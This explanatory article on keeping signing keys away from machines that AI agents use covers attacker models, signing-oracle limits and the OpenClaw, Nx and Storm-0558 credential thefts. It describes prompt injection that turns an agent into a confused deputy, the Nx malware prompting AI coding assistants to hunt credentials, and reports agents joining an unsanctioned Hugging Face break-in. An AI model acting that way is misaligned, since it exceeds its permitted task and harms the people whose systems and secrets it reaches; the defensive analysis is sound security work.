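# Keeping signing keys off the machines that AI agents use: key custody, hardware-held keys and what stolen credentials allow

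## Signing keys, device credentials and an attacker with root

Key custody is the branch of computer security that deals with where a cryptographic key is stored, who can use it and under what rules. Banks and the companies that issue website certificates have kept their most valuable keys in special-purpose hardware for decades. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. An agent needs credentials so that a code-hosting site or a cloud provider will accept the requests it makes on someone's behalf. It usually works on a machine that outsiders can influence through the pages it reads and the software it installs. Designers therefore increasingly keep the keys off that machine and let the agent ask for signatures.

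How much this helps depends on what an attacker gains by taking over the agent's machine completely. "Root" is the Unix name for full administrative control of an operating system, including the memory and files of every process. An attacker with root can copy a signing key stored in an ordinary file and use it elsewhere. If the key is locked in hardware, the attacker cannot copy it but can still make the hardware sign things.

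### What a signature proves

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The private key, also called the signing key, makes signatures, and the public key checks them. The owner can share the public key with anyone.

When an agent records a bug fix in Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, Git stores the change as a commit. This is a short text record containing a fingerprint of all the project's files, the fingerprint of the previous commit, a name, a date and a message. If the owner has switched signing on, Git passes this text to a signing program, which uses the private key to produce a signature, 64 bytes long under the common scheme Ed25519. Git adds the signature to the commit. The code-hosting site then uses the public key, which the owner registered earlier, to check that the signature matches the rest of the commit. If anyone later alters one character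 of the code, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

A valid signature on a commit proves that whoever controlled the private key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't show that a person read the change or that the agent had good reasons for making it. The date is weak evidence of when the commit was made, because the committing machine fills it in. If an attacker persuades the agent to commit a backdoor, that commit will still have a valid signature.

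The code-hosting site could run the check because the owner had registered a key there. Strangers can instead learn whose key is whose from certificates, which are signed records that tie a name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs them. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chain for a website. A CA signs the site's certificate, a root certificate that ships with the browser signs the CA's "intermediate" certificate, and the browser follows the links up to a root it trusts. Every certificate in the chain has its own key. Losing a key higher in the chain does more damage, because a thief with a CA's key can issue certificates in other people's names.

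Nobody can recall every copy of a certificate already in circulation, so the remedy for a lost key is revocation, which means telling verifiers to stop accepting the key, certificate or token. Revocation works only on verifiers that receive this instruction. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* credits Firefox's revocation systems with protecting users within 3 hours of the disclosure of a November 2026 incident at the certificate authority eMudhra. That figure is measured from disclosure. When a key is stolen quietly, the theft can go unnoticed for far longer before revocation begins.

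Many services recognise callers by a bearer secret instead of a signature. A bearer secret is a password, API key or token that works for anyone who presents it, from any machine. Proof of possession is stricter. The service sends the client a fresh random number, called a challenge, the client signs it with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key it has on file. An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature, because the next challenge will be different. Many device credentials, the keys or tokens a service uses to recognise a particular machine, work this way.

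However, once a client has proved that it holds the private key, the service usually issues a token that lasts about an hour, so that the client doesn't have to sign every request. That token is commonly another bearer secret, which an attacker on the machine can steal without obtaining the private key.

### Why to assume that the agent's machine will fall

An AI-facing host, meaning a machine on which an agent runs code or reads outside content, is more exposed than an ordinary server. The agent reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and bug reports. The model receives this text in the same stream as its owner's instructions, so an attacker can hide instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. The agent also installs software, and package managers often run a package's install script immediately, with the permissions of whoever started the installation, so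 one malicious package can let an attacker run code on the host.

The agent may also exceed its task with no outside attacker involved. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes the reasoning of agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to AI models' unsanctioned actions in general. He asked for strong safeguards from the outset and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

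That is not official advice to treat every agent's machine as hostile, and nobody has shown that most such machines are compromised at any given moment. The argument for assuming compromise rests on the consequences of being wrong. A designer who assumes it needlessly ends up with a separate signing service, which adds some delay and one more thing that can break, while one who wrongly assumes a clean machine loses the key. The second mistake is much worse for a key that signs software releases or logs in to a whole company's systems, but it may not be for a throwaway key on a test project.

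### Four attackers

In a typical careful setup, the agent works under its own user account inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose operating system is called the guest. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine on a physical host and keeps it separate from the host and from other virtual machines.

The weakest attacker controls only some of the text that the agent reads. This attacker has to hide instructions in that text, and the model may ignore them. If the model follows them, the attacker can get the agent to do anything it is able to do, from signing a commit to pasting the contents of a key file into a web form. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else.

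A stronger attacker has code running as the agent's user, so the model's judgement no longer matters. That code can read any file the account can, which on a developer's machine often includes private keys and saved tokens, and it can call any signing program the account can.

Separation between user accounts does not stop an attacker who has root in the guest. The attacker can read the memory of a signing program that runs under another user, replace the program that draws a confirmation box, edit the logs and set the clock.

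The strongest of the four attackers controls the host or the hypervisor. This attacker can pause the guest, copy or edit its memory, and take any key that a program on the host holds for the guest. A hardware security module (HSM) or an enclave may still resist this attacker. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys inside and does the signing itself. An enclave is an isolated compute environment whose memory the surrounding operating system cannot read.

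### Copying, misusing and forging

Reports of break-ins often confuse three kinds of attack involving signing keys. Copying a key means obtaining the key itself, which the attacker can then use elsewhere and later. Misusing a key means getting its holder, or the device that contains it, to sign something the owner did not intend. Forging means producing a valid signature on a message that the key never signed.

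The press uses "forged" more loosely, and a journalist may well apply it to a login token that a thief made with a stolen key. Cryptographically, that token is genuine because the real key signed it, and checking the signature cannot show who held the key at the time.

Where the key lies decides which of these an attacker can manage.

| Where the key lies | Attacker controls text the agent reads | Code as the agent's user | Root in the guest | Control of the host |
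|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file that the agent's user can read | copies, if the agent complies | copies | copies | copies |
| A program under another account in the same guest | misuses, if the agent complies | misuses | copies | copies |
| A program on the host, outside the virtual machine | misuses, if the agent complies | misuses | misuses | copies |
| Hardware that never releases its keys | misuses, if the agent complies | misuses | misuses | misuses |

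The table assumes that each boundary works as designed and that the guest has some channel for requesting signatures. Without that channel, an attacker would have nothing to misuse, but the agent could not sign anything either. The easiest improvement on a plain file is to keep the key under a separate account inside the guest, but this fails once the attacker has root. Moving the key out of the guest protects it even then. The table does not use the word "forges" because controlling a machine does not by itself let anyone forge a signature.

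### Root as a signing oracle's customer

Cryptographers state that last claim precisely as existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published this definition in 1988, and it is still the standard definition of a secure signature scheme. It describes a game between an adversary and a challenger who holds the key.

1. The challenger generates a key pair (pk, sk) and gives the public key pk to the adversary.
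2. The adversary submits messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q of its own choosing, picking each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, and receives a valid signature on every one.
3. The adversary outputs a message m\* and a signature σ\*. It wins if σ\* passes the check for m\* under pk and m\* is not among m₁, …, m_q.

The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability. An adversary is "efficient" if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in the key length, and a probability is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. This is a severe test because the adversary chooses every message and can win with a gibberish m\*.

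The party that answers in step 2 is a signing oracle, a device or service that signs whatever a caller with access submits. An attacker with root on a machine that uses a hardware-held key has the same kind of access. The attacker has the public key and can get the device to sign any message, but cannot read sk. If the scheme is unforgeable, an attacker who loses access to the machine is left with valid signatures only for messages the device actually signed, and cannot use them to produce signatures for other messages.

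The game differs from a real machine in a few ways. In the game the signer is a sealed box, but a real chip takes measurable time and draws measurable power, and an attacker with root is well placed to time it. Under ECDSA, another very common scheme, anyone who has a valid signature (r, s) can also turn it into a second valid signature (r, n − s) on the same message, where n is a fixed public number. The definition does not count this as forgery because the message was already signed, but a service that detects replays by comparing signature bytes will miss a replay that uses the second signature.

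The larger gap is that unforgeability doesn't limit how harmful the signed messages can be. It limits the attacker to signatures on messages that went through the device, but step 2 allows any message, including "publish this release" and "enrol this new device".

### What half an hour of root is worth

A design can therefore limit the damage by limiting the requests. Take an attacker who holds root for T = 30 minutes, a signer that makes at most r = 2 signatures a minute, and a service that answers each signed proof with a token lasting L = 60 minutes. Then

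signatures obtained ≤ r × T = 2 × 30 = 60,

access ends by T + L = 30 + 60 = minute 90.

The second line holds because the attacker cannot obtain a token after minute 30. The two limits are independent. Without a rate limit, a device that can make ten signatures a second could make 18,000 in the half hour, but access would still end by minute 90.

If the attacker copies the key in the first minute, both limits disappear. The attacker can then sign on another machine, at any speed, until the owner revokes the key, even if the agent's host is wiped. If the owner discovers the theft and revokes the key after ten days, the attacker has access for 14,400 minutes instead of 90, plus the remaining life of any token issued just before revocation, unless the service also cancels tokens.

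The 90-minute bound mainly assumes that the attacker can neither copy the key nor collect post-dated signatures. If the device will sign proofs that carry future dates, an attacker with root for half an hour could collect 60 of them, dated an hour apart, and keep access for about 60 hours. The service can prevent this by requiring a signature over a random challenge, which the attacker cannot sign before the service issues it.

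Some smaller conditions are easy to get wrong:

- The rate limiter has to sit outside the guest, because an attacker with root can reset a counter inside it.
- A limiter that starts afresh on each clock minute would allow 62 signatures, as 30 minutes that begin mid-minute touch 31 clock minutes.
- The tokens must not be renewable without a new signature.
- The service must not let one of the 60 signatures enrol a key of the attacker's own.

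The time limit also applies only to things that expire. Signed Git commits do not, so 60 malicious commits stay validly signed after minute 90, and someone has to find and remove them.

### The mathematics underneath, in December 2026

All of this assumes that the signature scheme is sound. Where cryptographers can prove that a scheme is unforgeable, the proof is conditional: if a certain mathematical problem is hard, no efficient adversary can forge a signature. These problems involve operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two very large primes, which is far easier than recovering them from the product. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on that difference. Ed25519 and ECDSA depend on elliptic curves. Their private key is a number d, and their public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed public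 point on the curve. Computing Q from d takes a tiny fraction of a second, but computing d from Q should be infeasible.

An attacker who could compute a private key from its public key would not need access to the agent's machine. Certificates contain public keys, and code-hosting sites publish those of their users, so the attacker could compute the private key on their own computer, and even the best hardware custody would not protect it.

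Two pieces of news from the week of 30 November 2026 bear on this and are easy to confuse. The first concerns the replacements for today's algorithms. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" schemes, including ML-DSA for signatures, that should also withstand quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind these schemes, which its unreleased Claude model had found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported no immediate danger. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi) quotes at length a review group of more than 20 cryptographers, who judged that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the standards and advised continuing the move to them.

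The second concerns cryptography now in use, and its details are secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, along with quantum computing, a significant threat. On the same day the NSA and two other US bodies stated jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement, though a security executive it quotes thought the agencies were answering different questions.

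A day later Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published papers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both companies are withholding their methods and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

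In its own statement on 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports the existing dates, set in October, under which NIST would deprecate the vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The NCSC, by contrast, kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work.

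No government has said which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred them from the NSA's list of algorithms to look out for. The list names Ed25519 and also covers the widely used curve P-256, which is not among the approved curves. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and noticed that RSA was not on the list. Gongora quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, whom the AI companies had briefed, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Mozilla, which has no inside knowledge, assumes that at least one common system may now be within reach of well-resourced states. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports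 that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believe a practical break exists today.

Valsorda's inference looks like the best available reading of the list, and browser makers are acting as if it might be right. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. By Hurst's count, about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with such a key.

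The NSA warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A key that nobody can extract from a chip may thus sit in a chip that cannot be updated to use a stronger algorithm. Even after the key is replaced, someone who can break the old scheme can still forge signatures under it for as long as a verifier accepts the old public key. The Ed25519 key that signed the agent's commit belongs to the family Valsorda worries about, and the advice for such keys is to move to ones that combine Ed25519 with ML-DSA.

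Stealing a key from a poorly protected folder is far easier than computing one, and getting a well-protected key to sign the wrong thing may be easier still. Investigators need to establish where the key was stored, whether the attacker could copy it, what the attacker could get signed, and what ended the access.

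## A device key copied from an AI agent's folder: the OpenClaw theft of February 2026

A key in an ordinary file is the easiest kind to copy. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had taken one from the folder of the AI agent OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, handles messages and executes commands. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, and by the time of the theft it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, according to The Hacker News.

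The malware was an infostealer, a program that searches an infected computer for passwords and other secrets and sends them to its operator. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018. It ran a broad file-grabbing routine that looked for sensitive file types and for folders with particular names, including `.openclaw`, but it had no component written specifically for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock thinks the malware was meant to collect ordinary secrets and picked up the assistant's whole working context by chance.

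### What left the machine, and what Hudson Rock inferred

The settings file, `openclaw.json`, contained the owner's email address and a gateway token, which is a bearer secret for OpenClaw's central program. `device.json` contained the device's public and private keys in plain text. The malware also took `soul.md`, which sets out how the assistant should behave, and the assistant's memory files.

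Hudson Rock observed the theft of these files from one victim. It said a thief could use the token to connect to the victim's assistant, or use the key to sign messages as the victim's device and perhaps reach encrypted logs and cloud services. It did not report that anyone had logged in with the token or signed anything with the key. Its warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity came from an automated assessment by the company's own AI system. Hudson Rock also judged that the memory files probably held private messages and calendar entries, partly because the assistant's instructions in `soul.md` were to be bold about reading and organising things.

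The case is therefore good evidence that a routine sweep can steal an agent's device key, but it doesn't show what thieves do with such a key.

### How the key identifies a device

OpenClaw's command-line tool, web page and phone apps all connect to its central program, the gateway. The steps below follow the project's current documentation, mainly *Gateway protocol auth* and *Gateway protocol*. The victim's February version may have differed in detail.

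1. **Registration.** The client generates an Ed25519 key pair. Its device ID is a fingerprint of the public key, computed with the hash function SHA-256, as *Ed25519 Device Authentication*, an outside reading of the source code, shows. The gateway's owner has to approve each new ID, but a client on the same machine as the gateway usually gets approval automatically.
2. **Challenge.** Each time a client connects, the gateway sends it a fresh random number and the current time.
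3. **Signature.** The client signs a message that includes the random number, its device ID, a token, and the role and permissions it is asking for. It sends back the signature along with its public key.
4. **Grant.** The gateway checks that the public key matches the ID, that the signature is valid and recent, and that the random number is the one it sent. It then admits the client and can issue a device token, a bearer secret limited to the role and permissions that the owner approved.

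The two roles are "operator", which controls the assistant, and "node", which gives the assistant access to a device's abilities, such as a phone's camera or a computer's command line.

This proof of possession does not stop someone who has the private key. Ed25519 always produces the same signature from the same key and message, so the thief's computer and the victim's would respond to a given challenge with identical bytes. The newest signature format also covers the device type and operating system, but the client reports those details itself, so a thief can copy the victim's.

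OpenClaw tells users who are changing computers to stop the gateway, pack the whole `.openclaw` folder into an archive and unpack it on the new computer. The identity therefore depends little on the machine, and an infostealer that takes the folder has already copied the files needed for the move.

### What the token opens and what the key adds

The gateway token is the more immediately useful of the two stolen secrets. OpenClaw treats anyone with the token as a trusted operator. On the gateway's web endpoints, including one that invokes the assistant's tools directly, the token alone gives a caller all the default operator permissions, even if the caller asks for fewer. According to OpenClaw, the assistant in a default setup can also run commands on its host without asking for approval. So a thief who has the token and can reach the gateway may be able to run code on the victim's computer.

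A thief who has only the stolen files cannot reach a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine. Hudson Rock noted this limit but did not report whether this victim's gateway was open to the internet. The security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News.

The gateway's main connection is stricter than its web endpoints, because a remote client with the right token but an unknown device ID has to wait for the owner's approval. The stolen private key removes that wait by letting the thief appear as a device the owner has already approved. The client also has to send a token, which this thief also had. What the thief could then do depends on that device's role and permissions, which Hudson Rock did not give.

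In OpenClaw versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24, an attacker with the gateway token did not need the stolen device key. *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*, an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, describes a bug that let a client with the token generate a new device key and claim administrator permissions before anyone had approved the key.

### Taking the access back

Replacing the token is fairly simple. OpenClaw's *Incident response* tells owners to stop the gateway, close it to the network, set a new token, and then replace the secrets on remote clients.

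Replacing the stolen key also means replacing the device ID, because the ID is the key's fingerprint. The owner has to remove the device's pairing from the gateway and pair again with a newly generated key. OpenClaw has a separate command for revoking the device's token, but that cancels only the bearer secret and leaves the key approved. The automatic approval of local clients also seems to create a risk. If the owner removes the pairing but leaves the old key on disk, the local client could reconnect with it and the gateway could approve it again automatically, which would make the thief's copy valid again.

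Before version 2026.3.31, replacing a device token did not close connections that were already open, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026). In February, replacing the token alone would not have disconnected a thief who was already connected. Stopping the gateway first, as the incident guide advises, ends those connections.

Nobody has published what the victim did after the theft, so it isn't known whether or when the stolen secrets stopped working. Revoking them would not help with the memory files.

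### Where OpenClaw keeps the key now

OpenClaw has since changed the file that holds the key. OpenClaw's *State, session, and plugin repairs* describes an upgrade step that moves the device's identity from `device.json` into a row of `openclaw.sqlite`, a SQLite database stored in one ordinary file. By late November 2026 the clients' private keys and saved tokens had their own database, `credentials.sqlite`, according to OpenClaw's *Database schemas*. That page describes which program may use the file and when, but doesn't mention encrypting the keys or tying them to a chip in the computer.

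This seems to improve reliability more than secrecy. Any program that can read the file can open it with free tools. Malware that takes only `.json` files would now miss the key, but malware that copies the whole folder would still get it. The Mac app is a partial exception. According to OpenClaw's *Database layout*, it keeps its identity in the system's `Application Support` folder, so a search for `.openclaw` would miss it until someone added the other path.

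OpenClaw stored other secrets the same way as the device key. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found pairing credentials, API keys and login tokens in unencrypted files. It rated the problem critical and recommended using the operating system's keychain, a protected store for secrets. OpenClaw also kept a private key for Nostr, a social network on which a user's identity is a key pair, as plain text in its configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41385* (2026), before version 2026.3.31 a caller could retrieve that key through an ordinary configuration request, without needing access to the disk.

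### How many credentials thieves collect, and how fast they use them

The OpenClaw theft had one victim, but the attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, was the same kind of theft on a larger scale. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx whose install script searched developers' machines for credentials and posted them to public GitHub repositories. Where the script found an AI coding assistant, it prompted the assistant to help with the search. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

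Someone stole a key that the AI evaluation group METR used to call models, then used it for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 of credits. The key was a bearer secret, so the thief needed nothing else from METR to use it.

The ARTEX case of November 2026 is at the other end of the range. Only five minutes passed between the start of a search of GitHub and the removal of data from Azure Key Vault, the Microsoft service in which companies store their secrets. An owner alerted at the first suspicious request would have had almost no time to act. Expiry times don't help much at this speed either, because even a token that lasts an hour, which is short by current standards, would remain valid throughout the theft. Short lifetimes would have helped METR a great deal, because its thief needed the key to keep working for weeks.

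None of these cases involved an agent's device key, and a personal assistant is a less obvious target than a company's cloud account. But they are a reason not to assume that a stolen credential will go unused until its owner notices the theft.

### File permissions and disk encryption

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends folder permissions that admit only the owner's account and full-disk encryption, which are the usual protections for secrets on disk. It also recommends a separate user account for the gateway if several people share the machine. Its advice to "treat disk access as the trust boundary" is accurate, but it means that any program able to read the files can copy the secrets in them.

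File permissions keep out other accounts but not programs the owner runs, such as an infostealer installed by mistake. Hudson Rock did not say what permissions the stolen files had, but they would not have stopped malware running as the files' owner.

The same goes for OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* points out that every skill could read the one plain-text file that held the assistant's API keys. Researchers had found 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public registry, and the count later passed 800, about a fifth of the total. The campaign behind them mainly targeted the API key file. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but its point about permissions is right.

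Full-disk encryption protects the files on a laptop stolen while it is switched off. But once the owner has started the machine and logged in, the operating system decrypts files for any program allowed to read them.

Encrypting the key file offers only limited protection, because OpenClaw has to be able to sign while its owner is asleep. Whatever unlocks the file must therefore be available to the owner's account without a typed password, and malware in that account can usually use it too. Infostealers already do this to Chrome, and Hudson Rock expects their makers to add modules that decrypt OpenClaw's files the same way. A keychain is harder to get past because it can check which program is requesting access.

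Running the gateway under a separate account stops an infostealer running under the owner's account from reading the key, but it doesn't protect the key from the agent. The agent's commands normally run under the gateway's account, so one successful prompt injection is enough to read the file unless the owner also sandboxes those commands.

An attacker with root can get past all of these protections, including keychains and encrypted files, by waiting until OpenClaw loads the key into memory and reading it there. The owner can prevent that only by moving the key into a chip that signs without releasing it, or to a proxy on another machine that adds the credential to approved requests.

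## A stolen token-signing key: Microsoft and Storm-0558, 2023

The device key stolen from the OpenClaw folder let a thief pass as one approved device. A key stolen from a sign-in service can let a thief pass as many users, because applications accept what it signs as proof of who a user is. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft says is based in China, used such a key to read the email of senior American officials. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and security executives.

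### How a sign-in service issues tokens

When someone signs in to a web application with a work or personal account, the application usually doesn't see the password. It sends the user to a sign-in service, the issuer, which checks the password and any second factor. The issuer then writes a short statement identifying the user, signs it with its private key and sends the signed statement, called a token, to the user's browser. The browser presents the token to the application, which checks the signature with the issuer's published public key. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that the application trusts any request that passes this check.

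The application doesn't have to contact the issuer about each token, which makes the system fast. It also means the application would not detect a token that the issuer had never issued.

Here is a simplified token, with made-up names. Real ones pack the same information into a compact string.

```
header      key        consumer-key-2016
            algorithm  RSA
claims      issuer     Example sign-in
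            audience   Example Mail
            user       a.jones
            issued     15 May 2023, 09:00
            expires    15 May 2023, 10:00
signature   sign(private key, header + claims)
```

The header identifies the public key the application should use. The claims list the token's issuer, intended application, user and lifetime. The signature covers the header and the claims, so a user can't change "a.jones" to "b.smith" unnoticed.

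Someone who holds the private key can fill in every field of a token and then sign it. The token can name any user and have an expiry date years away. The key name must be on the issuer's published list, and the issuer and audience must match what the application expects, but none of these values is secret.

A careful application therefore makes four checks:

1. It finds the named key on the issuer's published list.
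2. It checks the signature with that key.
3. It checks the issuer, the audience and the dates.
4. It checks that this particular key may sign for this kind of account.

The fourth check is called scope validation. The signature check can't replace it, because a signature made with the wrong key from the list is still mathematically valid.

### How a consumer key opened corporate mail

Microsoft runs two sign-in systems, each with its own signing keys. One serves consumers' personal accounts, such as Hotmail addresses, and is more than 20 years old. The other, now called Entra ID, serves companies and governments. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft made in 2016, which should have worked only for personal mail.

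Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the stolen consumer key also worked for corporate mail. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for its consumer and corporate systems in one place, to support applications that served both kinds of customer. It told developers in its documentation to check which accounts each key was valid for, but the software library it gave them checked only the signature. In 2022 Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, switched to the combined list. Its developers assumed the library also checked the key's scope, so they didn't add that check. From then on, Exchange Online would open a corporate mailbox for a token signed with a consumer key.

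The key may have become more powerful after the theft. If Storm-0558 took it in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it would at first have given access only to personal mailboxes, and a Microsoft update a year later would have added corporate ones. Microsoft doesn't know when the group noticed the change, and guesses that it did so by trial and error.

A second flaw let the group renew its access without signing anything again. Outlook's web version had a function that issued access tokens for mail, and it would issue a new token in exchange for one it had issued earlier.

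The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft first posted that about 25 organisations were affected, but later gave the Board the figure of 22. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

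The Board concluded that the key and the validation flaw together gave the group full access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The group therefore chose to target only a small number of victims. Microsoft believes the group weighed what it wanted to read against the risk of discovery.

Microsoft and the Board both call these tokens forged, in the looser sense of the word, since the group signed them with a copied key. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tried to re-create the attack, it could imitate how the group downloaded mail but could not produce the token, because it didn't have the key.

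### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule checks a log of which applications open which messages and looks for departures from the usual pattern. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

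Luck played a part, and so did money, because Microsoft sold that log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June and could not check its past records because Microsoft had not collected them. Microsoft first gave 21 June as the date the group got in, but later logs put it at 6 June.

Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the attackers had stolen properly issued tokens from infected devices, and on that advice Britain's NCSC spent two days gathering victims' devices. Microsoft's analysts then found that the mail system's sign-in records matched no tokens in the issuer's logs. On 26 June they established that a consumer key had signed the tokens. No Microsoft system signs corporate tokens with a consumer key, so the analysts could identify the group's requests across every customer.

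The group kept reading email during those ten days. The State Department had found six compromised accounts by 19 June. According to the Board, the group accessed six more between 21 and 24 June, and investigators later found a thirteenth.

### Nobody has shown how the key got out

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, ranging from an insider taking it as Microsoft was creating it to an attacker breaking public-key cryptography with a quantum computer. Nine months later, Microsoft had confirmed none of them.

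In September 2023 it had sounded much surer. Microsoft announced that its technical investigation was over and described a probable chain of events:

- In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory.
- A software bug let the signing key into the snapshot, which should have left it out.
- Staff moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network.
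- Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system.

Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough, but it presented the crash dump as something it had found. In a correction dated 12 March 2024, Microsoft said it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also revised its account of the bug, which affected whether a dump could leave the secure system, not whether the key could be in it.

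The Board learned in November 2023 that Microsoft had known about the error since soon after publication. Microsoft considered the mistakes "not material" and corrected them only after repeated questions. The Board rightly disagreed, because customers will judge the risk differently if they believe the company has found and closed the hole than if they know that nobody has found it.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that staff mistakes let the key leave the signing system, and that the group then reached it through the engineer's account. Storm-0558 did compromise that account. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and the group had probably compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Between April and August 2021, the group searched Microsoft's documents for material on identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting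 this intrusion to the key, and the Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also taken other keys. *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, still referring in April 2025 to attack vectors "we suspect the actor used".

The crash-dump theory seems to make sense only if the signing program held the key in its ordinary memory, where a snapshot could capture it. Software could then copy the key, as in OpenClaw's arrangement, although the network around Microsoft's key was far more restricted.

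### Worse than a stolen password

A thief with a stolen password still has to log in, and the token issuer can demand a second factor, block a login from an unusual country or record a failed attempt. Storm-0558 signed its own tokens with the stolen key and bypassed the issuer, so none of these defences applied and the issuer's logs contained no login. The victims could detect the group only by monitoring activity in their mailboxes.

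The signing key also let the group forge tokens for any user, whereas a password belongs to one person. To read an official's mail, the group needed to know which account was the official's, but it didn't need the official's password or any other secret the official held.

Changing passwords did not help either, because the attackers did not need passwords to get in. Congressman Bacon first heard from Microsoft through an email that asked for a password change. Bacon thought it looked fraudulent and sensibly changed the password without using the link.

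The cloud security company Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many types of application besides mail. The Board agreed that the group could have used it on other Microsoft services and on outside companies' applications that trusted Microsoft's sign-in. Microsoft is confident, based on its logs, that the group used it only for mail.

This also matters for AI agents, because many of them get their access from the same kind of issuer. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) promotes Entra identities for companies' AI agents. Even if a company keeps an agent's device key in hardware and demands proof of possession at every login, a thief with the issuer's key would bypass both protections by forging a token that names the agent.

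### Removing the key from the trusted set

Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive". It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and by 2023 the key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens. But its public half was still on the list that applications trusted, so they would accept tokens the thief signed with it. A key is not retired until verifiers reject it, even if the issuer has stopped using it.

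Microsoft dates the shutdown as follows:

- On 26 June, Outlook's web version stopped renewing tokens in the way the group had exploited.
- On 27 June, it stopped accepting tokens signed with the stolen key, which ended the group's access to corporate mail.
- On 29 June, Microsoft finished replacing all the consumer signing keys that had been valid at the time.
- On 3 July, it blocked the key for the affected personal accounts, so that tokens the group had already made stopped working there.

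The Board dates the key's invalidation to 24 June but the discovery of its role to 26 June, so Microsoft's sequence is more plausible.

Removing a key from the trusted list invalidates the tokens signed with it, whatever expiry date a thief has written into them. But applications often keep a copy of that list or exchange a token for a session of their own, so a thief's access can outlast the key's removal. Microsoft had to clear stored data in several systems to cancel what the group had derived from the key. This seems to have worked, because the group tried and failed to make new tokens with the old key, then went back to phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords.

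### Scope, age and a record of what was issued

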